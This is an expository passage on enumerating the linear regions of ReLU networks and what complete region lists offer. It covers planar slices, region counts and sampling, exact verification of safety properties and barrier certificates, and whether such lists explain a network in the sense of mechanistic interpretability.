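Restricting a ReLU network to a plane through its input space gives a ReLU network whose two inputs are the plane's coordinates. Only the first layer's weights and biases change. You can therefore use any method for two inputs, as well as the check on corners, edges and regions.

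SplineCam, by Humayun and colleagues, starts with a polygon in the plane. It calculates where the first-layer lines cross one another and the polygon's sides, then joins neighbouring crossings on each line to form a graph. Each region's boundary is a loop in this graph. The program finds the loops with a breadth-first search that uses every inner edge twice, once in each direction. It then repeats the process inside each region with the next layer's lines.

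SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for one layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues call the method exact "up to machine precision", so rounding problems still apply.

Each region in the slice belongs to a different activation region, so the number of regions in the slice is also a lower bound on the number in the full input space. Two regions that share an edge in the slice are normally neighbours in the full space, but regions that don't touch in the slice may still touch elsewhere. Any wrong output found in the slice is a real error of the network, but finding none doesn't rule out errors on inputs outside the slice.

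The choice of plane matters too. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) show a slice through three cat photos in 4,096-dimensional space. The slice contains a very large number of regions, packed much more densely in some parts than in others. But nearly every point in it is a blend of the three photos, so even a perfect picture of this plane reveals little about other photos. They leave slices with more than two dimensions to future research.

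### Bounded boxes

The box of pixel values between 0 and 1 that Serra and colleagues used contains every valid image, so restricting the list to that box leaves out no region containing a valid image. For other data, the count depends on the size of the box. In the worked network, the square from −0.2 to 0.2 meets only four of the 13 regions, and a square centred on the origin has to extend beyond 3/2 in each direction to include part of the interior of all 13.

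Lezeau and colleagues derive a size that is always large enough to reach every linear region. They write the network's function as p − q, where p and q are each the maximum of several affine functions. They evaluate the affine functions in p at the origin and subtract the smallest value from the largest, do the same for q, and keep the larger difference. The size is this difference multiplied by the Hoffman constant, which limits how far a point can be from satisfying a set of inequalities, relative to how badly it violates them.

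Small weights can put regions very far from the origin. For max(0, x − 5), the difference at the origin is 5 and the constant is 1, so the box has to reach x = 5. Changing the function to max(0, x/100 − 5) leaves the difference at 5 but raises the constant to 100, and the second region then starts at x = 500.

The exact constant takes a lot of computation. It is defined as a maximum over all full-dimensional overlaps between a piece of p and a piece of q, and these overlaps already divide the input space at least as finely as the linear regions do. Lezeau and colleagues also give a faster estimate from random samples, but it can be too low, so it doesn't guarantee that the box is large enough.

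### Random parity constraints

*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number of regions in a box without listing them. The method starts with the integer program that has one 0/1 variable per neuron, and adds constraints that each require an odd number of 1s among a few randomly chosen neurons. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns. In the worked network, requiring exactly one of h1 and f to be on leaves 6 of the 13 patterns. If the program still has a solution after many constraints, it probably started with many patterns.

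They repeat this m times with new constraints. Suppose a solution remains after j + 1 constraints in a fraction 1/2 + δ of the repetitions, where δ is positive. They then conclude that there are more than 2ʲ patterns, with a probability of at least

1 − q^(m/2), where q = e^(2δ) / (1 + 2δ)^(1 + 2δ).

If a solution always remains, δ is 1/2 and q is about 0.68, so 28 repetitions give a probability of 99.5%.

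On MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons, this method was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting when there were many regions, but exact counting could be faster when there were fewer than about 4,000. Constraints on two neurons are quick to solve but give weaker bounds than constraints on five.

With such short constraints, the method gives only a lower bound. Serra and Ramalingam pair it with an upper bound that uses the weights to find neurons that can't switch. The upper bound closed 98% of the gap between the earlier bound and the true count for layers of 21 neurons and 1 neuron, but at most 2% when both layers had at least six neurons. The two bounds can help you compare networks, but they don't give any region's formula.

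### Sampling

The simplest method is to run random inputs through the network and count the different activation patterns. Each pattern belongs to a real region, so the count is a lower bound, but small regions are easy to miss. A region that fills a billionth of the box takes a billion samples to find on average.

Sampling finds a smaller share of the regions when the network has more inputs. In Balestriero and LeCun's test with 128 neurons, it found 77% of the regions with four inputs and 35% with eight.

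Evenly spaced samples have the same weakness. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) points out that large steps can skip small regions, and small steps can take too long. On the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), the worked network's output is zero at both ends and at the midpoint, so three evenly spaced samples miss the peak at (1/2, 1/2).

You can use the patterns that occur only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 3,000 of 10,000 random inputs each have a pattern that no other input in the sample has, the next input has about a 30% chance of landing in a new region. This Good–Turing estimate gives the share of the box that the undiscovered regions fill, but not how many there are. Sampling is therefore much better suited to averages over inputs, such as how often a classifier chooses a certain class, than to counting regions or finding the worst case.

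## Questions a complete list answers exactly

With a complete list of regions, you can find a network's exact maximum output by solving one linear program per region for the largest output there, then taking the largest result. Sampling can miss this worst case.

### Maximum, slope and unsafe inputs

Only four of the example network's 13 regions cover any area in the unit square, where x and y lie between 0 and 1. The linear programs include the walls between regions, where neighbouring formulas give the same value.

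| Pattern | Part of the square | Output f | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | x + y ≤ 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1101 | 1/2 ≤ x + y ≤ 1 | x + y − 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1111 | 1 ≤ x + y ≤ 3/2 | 3/2 − x − y | 1/2 |
| 1110 | x + y ≥ 3/2 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 1/2, and the network reaches it everywhere on the line x + y = 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the larger square from −2 to 2, the maximum is 3/2, at (2, −1) and (−1, 2). On the whole plane there is no maximum, because x − 1/2 grows without bound along the edge of region 1001.

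The steepest slope is the length of the longest coefficient vector in the table of formulas, so finding it doesn't require a linear program. The formulas 3/2 − x − 2y and 3/2 − 2x − y have slope √(1 + 4) = √5, or about 2.24, and all others are flatter. This is the network's Lipschitz constant, which means that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most √5 · r. A common shortcut multiplies together the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix, which gives √3 · √6, or about 4.24, nearly twice the true value. Within the unit square the constant is √2, because the two steepest regions lie outside it.

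Suppose a safety rule forbids outputs above 0.4 on the unit square. Adding f > 0.4 to each region's inequalities gives every violation. Here the violations form the band where x + y lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which covers 19% of the square. A verification tool would normally return a single counterexample, such as (1/2, 1/2).

The ACAS Xu collision-warning networks recommend the manoeuvre with the lowest score. One rule is that "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 34 of the 45 networks break it. A single counterexample proves that a network breaks the rule but doesn't show how often. For one of these networks, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives a provable lower bound of 2.35% on the share of inputs that break the rule. An exact percentage requires the volume of each unsafe piece, and volumes are much harder to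 compute than maxima when the network has many input variables.

### Decision boundaries, piece by piece

The decision boundary of a two-class classifier is where its output crosses a threshold. The boundary is flat in each region it crosses, so it is a union of flat pieces, as Humayun and colleagues state in a theorem. If the worked network classifies an input as "yes" when f > 1/4, six of its 13 regions contain a piece of the boundary. In region 1101, for example, the piece is the segment x + y = 3/4.

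Humayun and colleagues also sample images from the boundary. For a network trained on handwritten digits, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, which suggests the boundary was in the wrong place.

The list also gives the smallest change to an input that flips the network's answer. Xu and colleagues start in the region containing the input. In each region they visit, they look for the nearest point with the other answer, and they ignore everything farther away than the nearest such point found so far. From (0.2, 0.2), the nearest point on the worked network's boundary is (0.375, 0.375), about 0.25 away. Only four of the 13 regions come that close, so the search can skip the other nine.

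With three or more classes, Xu and colleagues look for the input that makes the true class least probable. They say the problem is convex in each region and that this guarantees the optimum. But the program maximises a convex function, which can have several local maxima, so an ordinary solver may stop at one that isn't the global maximum. To find out whether the class can change at all, you can instead solve one linear program per rival class, maximising the rival's score minus the true class's score.

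Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, counted boundary pieces for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers. They trained networks with layers of 30 neurons to separate two interlocking spirals, either in the ordinary way, with random noise added to the inputs, or on inputs altered to mislead the network (adversarial training). These are averages over ten runs:

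| Training | Boundary pieces | All regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% |
| With noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% |

Networks with fewer boundary pieces were also more robust to noise in the test inputs. Piwek and colleagues conclude that training should aim for a simple boundary, and that the number of boundary pieces is largely independent of the total number of regions. Their curves partly support the second claim, since the number of boundary pieces peaks later in training than the total number of regions. But the final averages don't show whether the robustness comes from fewer boundary pieces or fewer regions overall, because the number of boundary pieces is 18% to 21% of the number of regions under all three kinds of training. Piwek and colleagues call their method impractical for large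 models, especially those with many inputs or layers.

### Barrier certificates for control systems

A control system, such as a robot, has a velocity F(v) in each state v. To prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, engineers look for a barrier certificate, a function h that is positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. The system must also be unable to leave the set where h ≥ 0. A ReLU network can serve as h, but training doesn't guarantee that it meets these conditions.

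The system can leave the set only where h = 0. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that only the regions containing a full-sized piece of this boundary need checking. If w is the region's coefficient vector, h changes at the rate w·F(v) as the system moves, and this rate must not be negative anywhere on the piece. For a linear system, one linear program per region can check this, but nonlinear systems need slower solvers.

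To find the regions, the program takes one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it has located the boundary. It then follows the boundary from region to region. These are the largest two-layer networks they checked for each number of inputs:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions on the boundary | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|
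| 2 | 96 and 96 | 348 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 96 and 96 | 15,558 | 5.1 hours |
| 4 | 24 and 24 | 11,522 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 12 and 12 | 7,728 | 8.6 hours |

Following the boundary saves most of the work when there are few inputs. One layer of 96 neurons with three inputs normally has 147,537 regions, and the boundary touched 2,584 of them, or about 2%. With six inputs and 20 neurons, it touched 7,087 of about 60,460 regions, or about 12%.

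Ren and colleagues settled all 24 cases in their main comparison, proving 17 certificates correct and 7 wrong. An earlier exact method could confirm only five. Listing the regions usually took far longer than checking, although checking took 87% of the time for a six-input network with two layers of 8 neurons. Listing could probably be much faster. It took 4 seconds per region for the 24-neuron, six-input network in the table, while Gaines and Bi needed at most 0.3 processor-seconds per region for networks with 64 neurons.

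The search is complete only if the boundary is connected. A connected set can have a boundary in several parts, so checking one connected part of the safe set, as Ren and colleagues suggest, is not always enough. In the worked network, the set where f ≥ 1/4 is a single band with a separate boundary on each side. A search that starts on one side finds only three of the six pieces, so a certificate could pass even though the system can escape through the other side.

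### Optimising over networks with fewer regions

Chemical engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a slow simulation, then look for the inputs that give the best result. They usually solve this as an integer program, which avoids listing the regions. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, try to make this easier by removing regions from a network after training:

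1. Find neurons that are on for at most 10% of sample inputs, shift their biases so that they stay off, and delete them.
2. Merge neurons in the same layer whose outputs are nearly proportional, apart from a constant.
3. Find neurons that are on for at least 90% of the samples, and shift their biases so that they stay on.

The method skips any neuron that would need too large a shift, and it adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel the average error. In a small random network, the three steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44. The new network computes a slightly different function, so its exact optimum only approximates the original network's optimum.

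Plate and colleagues tested this on networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons, which approximate a function with several peaks. They trained some of the networks with a penalty on large weights. They also tried tighter values for M, which bounds each neuron's sum in the integer program. The table gives averages over five networks.

| Network | Regions | Solving time | With tighter M |
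|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 147 s | 49 s |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 49 s | 20 s |
| Trained with penalty | 8,560 | 10 s | 3.3 s |
| Trained with penalty, region-reduced | 7,045 | 10 s | 1.6 s |

Removing regions cut the solving time of the original networks by two thirds, but tightening M did the same without changing the function. The networks trained with the penalty have the most regions but take the least time, so the number of regions is a poor predictor of solving time. According to Plate and colleagues, earlier work found that such a penalty can reduce M and leave more neurons that never switch, both of which make the integer program easier to solve.

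The largest test problem is planning the production of aviation fuel. It contains three networks, with 2, 3 and 7 inputs, and 5,370 other variables. For networks trained with the penalty, region reduction cut the average solving time by about 40% with one hidden layer and 50% with two. The costs of the solutions usually changed by less than 1%. However, two cases with reduced networks had no solution, probably because small errors in the predicted product shares kept them from adding up to one.

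### Why verification tools avoid the full list

Most verification tools check one yes-or-no property at a time, and many use branch and bound. A branch-and-bound tool first computes a rough upper bound on the output for all allowed inputs. If the bound proves the property, the tool stops. Otherwise it splits the problem, by halving an input's range or by fixing a neuron as on or off, and bounds each part.

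To prove that the worked network's output never exceeds 2 on the unit square, it is enough to note that h1 and h2 are at most 1 and h3 is at least 0. The output is then at most 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 3/2, and the tool hasn't looked at a single region. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, it can split on h3:

- If h3 is off, x + y is at most 1, so x + y − 1/2 is at most 1/2.
- If h3 is on, x + y is at least 1, so 3/2 − x − y is at most 1/2.

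Each branch covers two regions, and the tool never has to determine whether the output neuron is on. This saves little work here, but in a network with 300 neurons, a branch that fixes ten of them can rule out up to 2²⁹⁰ patterns at once.

The ACAS Xu networks, on which *Reluplex* (2017) tested an early verification tool, are that size and have five inputs. If one of them has about as many regions as a single layer of 300 neurons, it has 20 billion. Listing them at the pace of Gaines and Bi's largest searches would take about five years. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gave tools 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks.

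A safety property usually concerns only part of the input space, which makes exact methods more competitive. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) computes the exact set of outputs before it checks a property. Its method did worse than ReluVal, a tool that repeatedly halves the input ranges, on a property that covers a large range of inputs and therefore many regions.

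Rough bounds can fail to settle a question if the tool doesn't keep splitting. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), exact analysis of one ACAS Xu property gave correct results except on three networks, where it reached the 48-hour time limit. The approximate analysis could verify only some of the networks.

Branch and bound also loses much of its advantage when the question is about all violations instead of one, because it can no longer stop at the first counterexample and has to keep splitting along the whole boundary of the unsafe set. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) compares methods that bound the probability of an unsafe output, and the branch-and-bound method timed out on every ACAS Xu test. The faster methods in that comparison leave some of the probability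 undecided and ignore regions below a minimum size.

### When the list is worth its cost

Once you have the list, answering a new question takes about one linear program per region. For Gaines and Bi's networks with 64 neurons, that is 1/64 of the linear programs needed to make the list, so if the list took 12 hours to make, each question would take about 11 minutes. If a verification tool can answer each question in two minutes, it will take less total time than the list however many questions you ask.

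With two inputs, maximising over a complete list of regions can be faster than solving an integer program. The original networks in Plate and colleagues' first test have about 6,700 regions. At Gaines and Bi's rate of at least 230 linear programs per second, one processor would need less than 30 seconds to maximise any linear function of the inputs and output over all of them. The integer program took longer than that even with tighter bounds, and it has to start again for each new objective.

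A full list is therefore a good choice for networks with two or three inputs that you want to ask many questions about. With four to six inputs, it can still be worth making if the question involves every region anyway, such as finding the steepest slope or the complete set of violations, or if you can restrict the list to a boundary. For a single safety property, or a network with many inputs, it is usually better to start with branch and bound.

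## Why a complete list may not explain the network

A full list of regions gives you the network's output for every input, but so do the weights, which take up much less space. Hardly anyone would call a printout of the weights an explanation, so a region list needs to offer something besides completeness to explain the network.

### What an explanation needs besides completeness

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, start from the same puzzle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight, can compute every output and can repeat any experiment exactly, but still don't understand the system. On their account, you understand a set of observations if you have a shorter description from which you could reproduce them or predict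 new ones. But a shorter description doesn't always help, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original.

The case against region lists therefore rests on what an explanation needs besides being complete:

- It must be short enough for someone to use.
- It must treat cases that belong together as one case.
- It must use terms that mean something to the reader.

Most region lists have too many rows, many of which nearly repeat others. In an image network, each formula also has one coefficient per pixel.

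These requirements depend on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation varies with the concepts people already have and what they want to do. An engineer who needs a guarantee may want far more detail than someone who only wants to steer the network roughly.

The argument also assumes that a shorter description exists. If a network has memorised random labels, there may be no exact description much shorter than the list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, however, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

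### Thirteen rows and one sentence

The worked network has 13 weights and biases. Its table has 13 formulas and 38 inequalities, two for each of the 19 walls, and each formula or inequality has three numbers. That makes 153 numbers, so even here the list is much longer than the weights and biases.

One sentence tells you more at a glance: the output is a ridge along the line x + y = 1 and zero elsewhere. This leaves out the ridge's height and width, but you can add them. Where x and y are both positive,

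f = max(0, 1/2 − |x + y − 1|),

which replaces four rows of the table. To cover the whole plane, let n = max(0, −x) + max(0, −y), the total size of any negative inputs. Then

f = max(0, 1/2 + n − |x + y − 1|).

The ridge is 1/2 high between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and beyond those points it gets higher and wider. This formula is as complete as the table, and even if the table is a poor explanation, you can use it to check the formula row by row. In region 1011, for example, y is at most 0 and x + y is greater than 1, so the formula gives 1/2 − y − (x + y − 1) = 3/2 − x − 2y, as the table does.

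The sentence also groups the regions better than the table does. It summarizes seven rows as "zero elsewhere" and describes the other six as the sides of one ridge. Neither description means much while x and y are just numbers. If they were doses of two medicines, a doctor could use "they work only when the total dose is close to 1", but not the 13 rows.

There is also a mechanical way to shorten the table. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, convert region lists into lattice form, which combines the formulas using only maxima and minima. For the worked network, this gives

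f = max(0, min(x − 1/2, 3/2 − x − 2y), min(y − 1/2, 3/2 − 2x − y), min(x + y − 1/2, 3/2 − x − y)).

The max-min form of f contains only the seven distinct formulas and no inequalities. Each minimum forms a separate ridge, and at every point f equals the highest ridge or zero, whichever is greater. Preto and Finger generated 1,100 random networks, and all but one of the lists met the condition for direct conversion. For the other list, the program would first have to split some regions further.

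Neither of these short forms describes how the network computes its output, because the network never computes n or |x + y − 1|. It adds the positive parts of x and y and, when h3 is active, subtracts twice the amount by which x + y exceeds 1. Another network could follow the one-line formula step by step, using the hidden neurons max(0, −x), max(0, −y), max(0, x + y − 1) and max(0, 1 − x − y). It would have the same 13 full-dimensional regions with the same output formulas.

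Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations in each layer. By the second standard, the one-line formula explains the second network but only describes the behaviour of the first. A region list is no better than the formula unless it includes the activation patterns, which at least show that h3 turns on between 1101 and 1111, where the slope reverses.

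### How long the lists get

Preto and Finger think listing a network's regions could help make it interpretable, and they consider the list more readable than a diagram of the network. But even a small network can have a list too long to read easily. Among their random networks with ten inputs and five layers of ten neurons, the largest list had 1,852 regions for inputs between 0 and 1. Its formulas alone contain 20,372 numbers, while the network has 561 weights and biases. Networks with five inputs and 50 neurons arranged in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions. Preto and Finger expect scaling problems with real networks, which are often larger.

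Random networks may differ from trained ones, but training doesn't make the lists short. Gaines and Bi's trained networks with 64 neurons and five inputs had about 5 million regions but only about 1,000 weights and biases.

A computer can still use a list that nobody can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. Calculating the network's exact maximum output is one such goal, so by this definition a list that a program uses for that calculation can contribute to understanding even if no person reads it. But the list doesn't help anyone who wants to predict the network's behaviour without a computer.

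### Rows that nearly repeat each other

Merging neighbouring regions with exactly the same formula is easy, and it reduces the worked network's 13 rows to 8. Near repeats are a bigger problem, because merging them makes the description inexact. Suppose a network approximates x² between 0 and 1 with 1,024 straight pieces of equal length that meet on the curve. The slopes of neighbouring pieces differ by only about 0.002. The exact list has 1,024 rows, but "x²" describes the network with an error of less than 0.0000003.

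*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* looks for this kind of redundancy in image classifiers. It follows 1,024 closed paths, each connecting a training image to copies of itself shifted by a few pixels. On each stretch of a path, it counts the regions and measures how far the network's output departs from a straight line between the two ends. If every region added its share of nonlinearity, the output should depart further on paths with more regions. The rank correlation between the number of regions and the size of the departure was only −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network, the data and the training method.

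Training on wrong labels made the mismatch between region counts and nonlinearity clearer. When some or all of the training labels were random, the output of an eight-layer VGG network departed further from a straight line along almost every path than it did with correct labels, but almost none of the paths crossed more regions. In a ResNet18, another standard image classifier, the paths usually did cross more regions.

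The same study trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 20% of the labels wrong. The number of regions rose with width, but the departure from a straight line peaked at the width where the network first fitted all its training labels, then fell along with the test error. The study concludes that neighbouring regions become more alike in larger networks.

This is an inference, because the experiment doesn't directly compare the formulas of neighbouring regions. Small, rapid zigzags would also stay close to a straight line, even though their slopes differ a lot. The paths cover only small shifts of training images. Still, the result is strong evidence that the number of rows is a poor measure of how complicated a function is near the data.

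Some of what a list records may also have little to do with the task. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks trained with different optimisation settings had regions of clearly different size and orientation, even though their accuracy was similar. Someone comparing the lists would find differences throughout and might not notice that the networks perform about equally well.

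Merging regions with similar formulas reduces the number of rows, but the list is then no longer exact, and you have to choose how much error to accept. In the x² example, replacing each group of 64 neighbouring pieces with one straight line leaves 16 rows and an error just under 0.001. With more inputs, a merged region may have a shape that takes many inequalities to describe, so fewer rows don't always make the description shorter.

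You can also drop regions instead of merging them. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* reports that Trimmel and colleagues (2021) kept only the regions that contain training data, which preserved part of the original network's performance. Plate and colleagues reduce the number of regions by changing the network, but they don't test whether people find the result easier to understand.

### One formula for one prediction

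A list with millions of rows may still explain a single prediction, because only one row applies to it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) take this position in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Their method, OpenBox, treats a classifier as a set of linear classifiers, one per region, and explains a prediction by the coefficients of the region's formula. A large positive coefficient means that raising that feature raises the score of the class. The explanation is exact and is the same for all inputs in a region.

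OpenBox lists only the regions that its inputs fall in. It runs the training examples through the network and stores each new activation pattern with its formula and inequalities. If a later input falls in a new region, OpenBox adds that region. It also removes redundant inequalities and uses the coefficients of the remaining ones to explain why an input belongs to its region.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small greyscale images of clothing, using networks with ten hidden neurons. The 8,000 training images of ankle boots and bags fell into 78 regions, and the 8,000 of coats and pullovers fell into 23. They compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, especially for coats and pullovers, while OpenBox's matched exactly. For about half of the test images, OpenBox gave the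 image and its nearest neighbour identical coefficients.

The coefficients were not always easy to read. For boots and bags, they highlighted recognisable parts such as the heel and the ankle, but Chu and colleagues describe the coefficients for coats and pullovers as "cluttered". The researchers then trained new networks with constraints that favour non-negative weights and many zeros. The new networks' coefficients clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulder of a pullover, and test accuracy was almost the same (86.7% instead of 86.8%). This is a good reason to train networks with these constraints from the start, but it doesn't make the original network's formulas any clearer.

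An exact formula can also mislead if you ignore where it applies. In the worked network, the inputs (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51) both give an output of 0.49, but the formula is x + y − 1/2 at the first and 3/2 − x − y at the second, so the coefficients of x and y are opposite. Raising x from the first input raises the output only for the first 0.01. The input then crosses the wall x + y = 1, and the output falls. You need to know where this wall is to see that both points are near the top of a ridge, which is why Chu and colleagues' use of the walls matters.

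Judging by Joyce and Verschelde's counts, practically every image probably has its own region in larger networks. The guarantee that inputs in the same region get the same explanation would then rarely apply to two different images. The formula still correctly describes how the output responds to very small changes in a particular input.

### Grouping regions by meaning

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call the regions, or polytopes, "a complete description of the input-output map". But they don't expect anyone to understand a network one region at a time. They suggest that a meaningful feature corresponds to a group of nearby regions with similar formulas. They apply this idea to the space of activations inside a network, which the later layers divide into regions just as the whole network divides the input space.

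Black and colleagues wanted an alternative to two common units of analysis, single neurons and directions. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, often have a clearer meaning, but that meaning can change with the strength of the signal. When the researchers scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network's answer changed to cheetah, although the direction was the same. Lengthening a vector can move it into regions where the network applies a different formula, and a description by direction alone doesn't show this.

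They tested three predictions, mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT2-small, a language model:

- **Small groups of regions have one meaning.** They recorded activation patterns for many inputs and grouped similar patterns with a clustering algorithm. In GPT2-small, this produced recognisable groups, such as different terms for the patients in a medical trial.
- **Walls are denser between different classes.** They divided the number of neurons whose states differ between two images by the distance between the images' activations. In a trained InceptionV1, this density was slightly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was statistically clear and grew towards the output. An untrained network didn't show it.
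- **Dense walls mark where a direction changes its meaning.** This was only partly right. Walls were densest when they scaled the activations down, about halfway to zero. When they scaled them up, the predicted class often changed where there were few walls.

The first result shows that the on/off patterns retain a lot of information about meaning, but not that regions capture something other methods miss. Clustering the activations gave groups with a clear meaning too, as did many directions that Black and colleagues found with a standard method. GPT2-small also uses smooth activation functions, so its on/off patterns don't define exact linear regions, and the claim of completeness doesn't apply to it.

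The experiments didn't use a list of regions either. Black and colleagues grouped the patterns of sampled inputs and interpreted each group by looking at the images or text in it.

The worked network shows another weakness of grouping regions by similar patterns. Black and colleagues expect regions whose patterns differ in one neuron to have similar formulas, unless some weights are unusually large. Regions 1101 and 1111 differ only in h3, but their slopes are opposite because h3 has a weight of −2. Regions 1100 and 1110 also differ only in h3 and have the same formula, but they lie on opposite sides of the ridge. A method that compares only patterns could group these two regions together despite the ridge between them.

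Black and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of studying a network through its regions justify the added difficulty. A direction is much easier to work with if it means the same thing everywhere than if its meaning may change across a huge number of regions. They also found no way to break a network down into features that people can understand one by one.

Later researchers accept the polytope study's criticisms more than its solution. Sharkey, who also co-led that study, and colleagues agree that individual neurons are poor units of analysis. Much of their discussion of alternatives concerns sparse dictionary learning, which describes activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, but they add that current methods lack solid theoretical foundations. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) agree that an interpretation has to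 account for the nonlinear layers, but they do this with an integral instead of regions.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

If understanding is a kind of compression, you can test it by how much computation it saves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The number of operations the program needs counts as the proof's length. A good explanation should give a short proof and a guaranteed minimum close to the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), recommends this test for causal explanations of how a network works, whatever method produced them.

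In the worked network, a program with the region list can prove that the output never exceeds 1/2 on the unit square by solving four linear programs. You can see the same bound immediately from the one-line formula, because n is 0 on the square and the absolute value can't be negative.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have an attention layer but no ReLU layer, so they don't have a region list. The counterpart to a complete list is to check all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. On inspection, the networks turned out to pay far more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and to copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues built proofs that use different amounts of this knowledge:

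| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three paths separately and ignore the order of the numbers | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker. Gross and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to small parts of the network that look like noise. Unless we know how the errors from these parts combine, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination.

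Yip and colleagues applied the same test to a network with a ReLU layer of 512 neurons. The network adds two numbers modulo 59, so the sum returns to 0 after 58. There are only 59², or 3,481, possible inputs, so you can easily check them all. They say that such a check provides "zero understanding" of how the layer works inside. If each input had its own region, a list of the regions that these inputs reach would be as long as the list of inputs.

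Their explanation starts from the way the network represents numbers, as angles on a circle. For a frequency k, each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes approximately

max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ)

to the score of each possible answer c, up to a scaling factor. The angles of the neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like adding up the areas of narrow rectangles under a curve, which approximates an integral. The integral over all angles is

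(2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

and this is largest when c is the correct sum. The network they studied most closely uses four such frequencies. Together they favour the right answer over all the others.

With this explanation, a program can bound the layer's error without running every input. Its running time is proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, instead of their product. For this network, that is roughly 69,000 steps instead of 228 million, ignoring constant factors.

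The guarantee is loose, however. The proven error bounds were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues say this is because they don't fully understand why the rectangles fit the curve so well. The explanation also doesn't fit every network. It requires every neuron's input and output to have the same main frequency, which was true in 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

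The integral also missed part of what the network does. It describes only the main signal, which should almost disappear for some pairs of a and b. A formula without this weakness fitted the network's actual scores better, explaining 98% of their variation instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal at twice each main frequency, which helps where the main signal fails. A complete list would include this effect, but a reader would have trouble finding it among the rows.

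### When a list is readable

A list of regions can be a good explanation. For example, an income tax with rising rates is a piecewise-linear function, and people usually explain it with a table of tax brackets. The table works because the function has only one input, the input is meaningful, there are few rows, and the rates differ enough to justify separate rows.

A network with one or two meaningful inputs can come close to this. With two inputs, you can draw the regions as a map and colour them by slope. Neighbouring regions with similar formulas then blend together without a merging algorithm. Even a map with thousands of regions can show a ridge or a plateau that would be hard to spot in a table.

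With more inputs, the formulas need to be sparse and the regions few. Chu and colleagues' constrained network for classifying boots and bags came closest. It placed all 8,000 training images in three regions, compared with 78 for the unconstrained network, and classified 99.9% of the test images correctly. Each formula still has 784 coefficients, but you can display them as a picture and make out a heel or the corner of a bag. The three formulas cover only the regions that contain training images, so the list is readable but incomplete.
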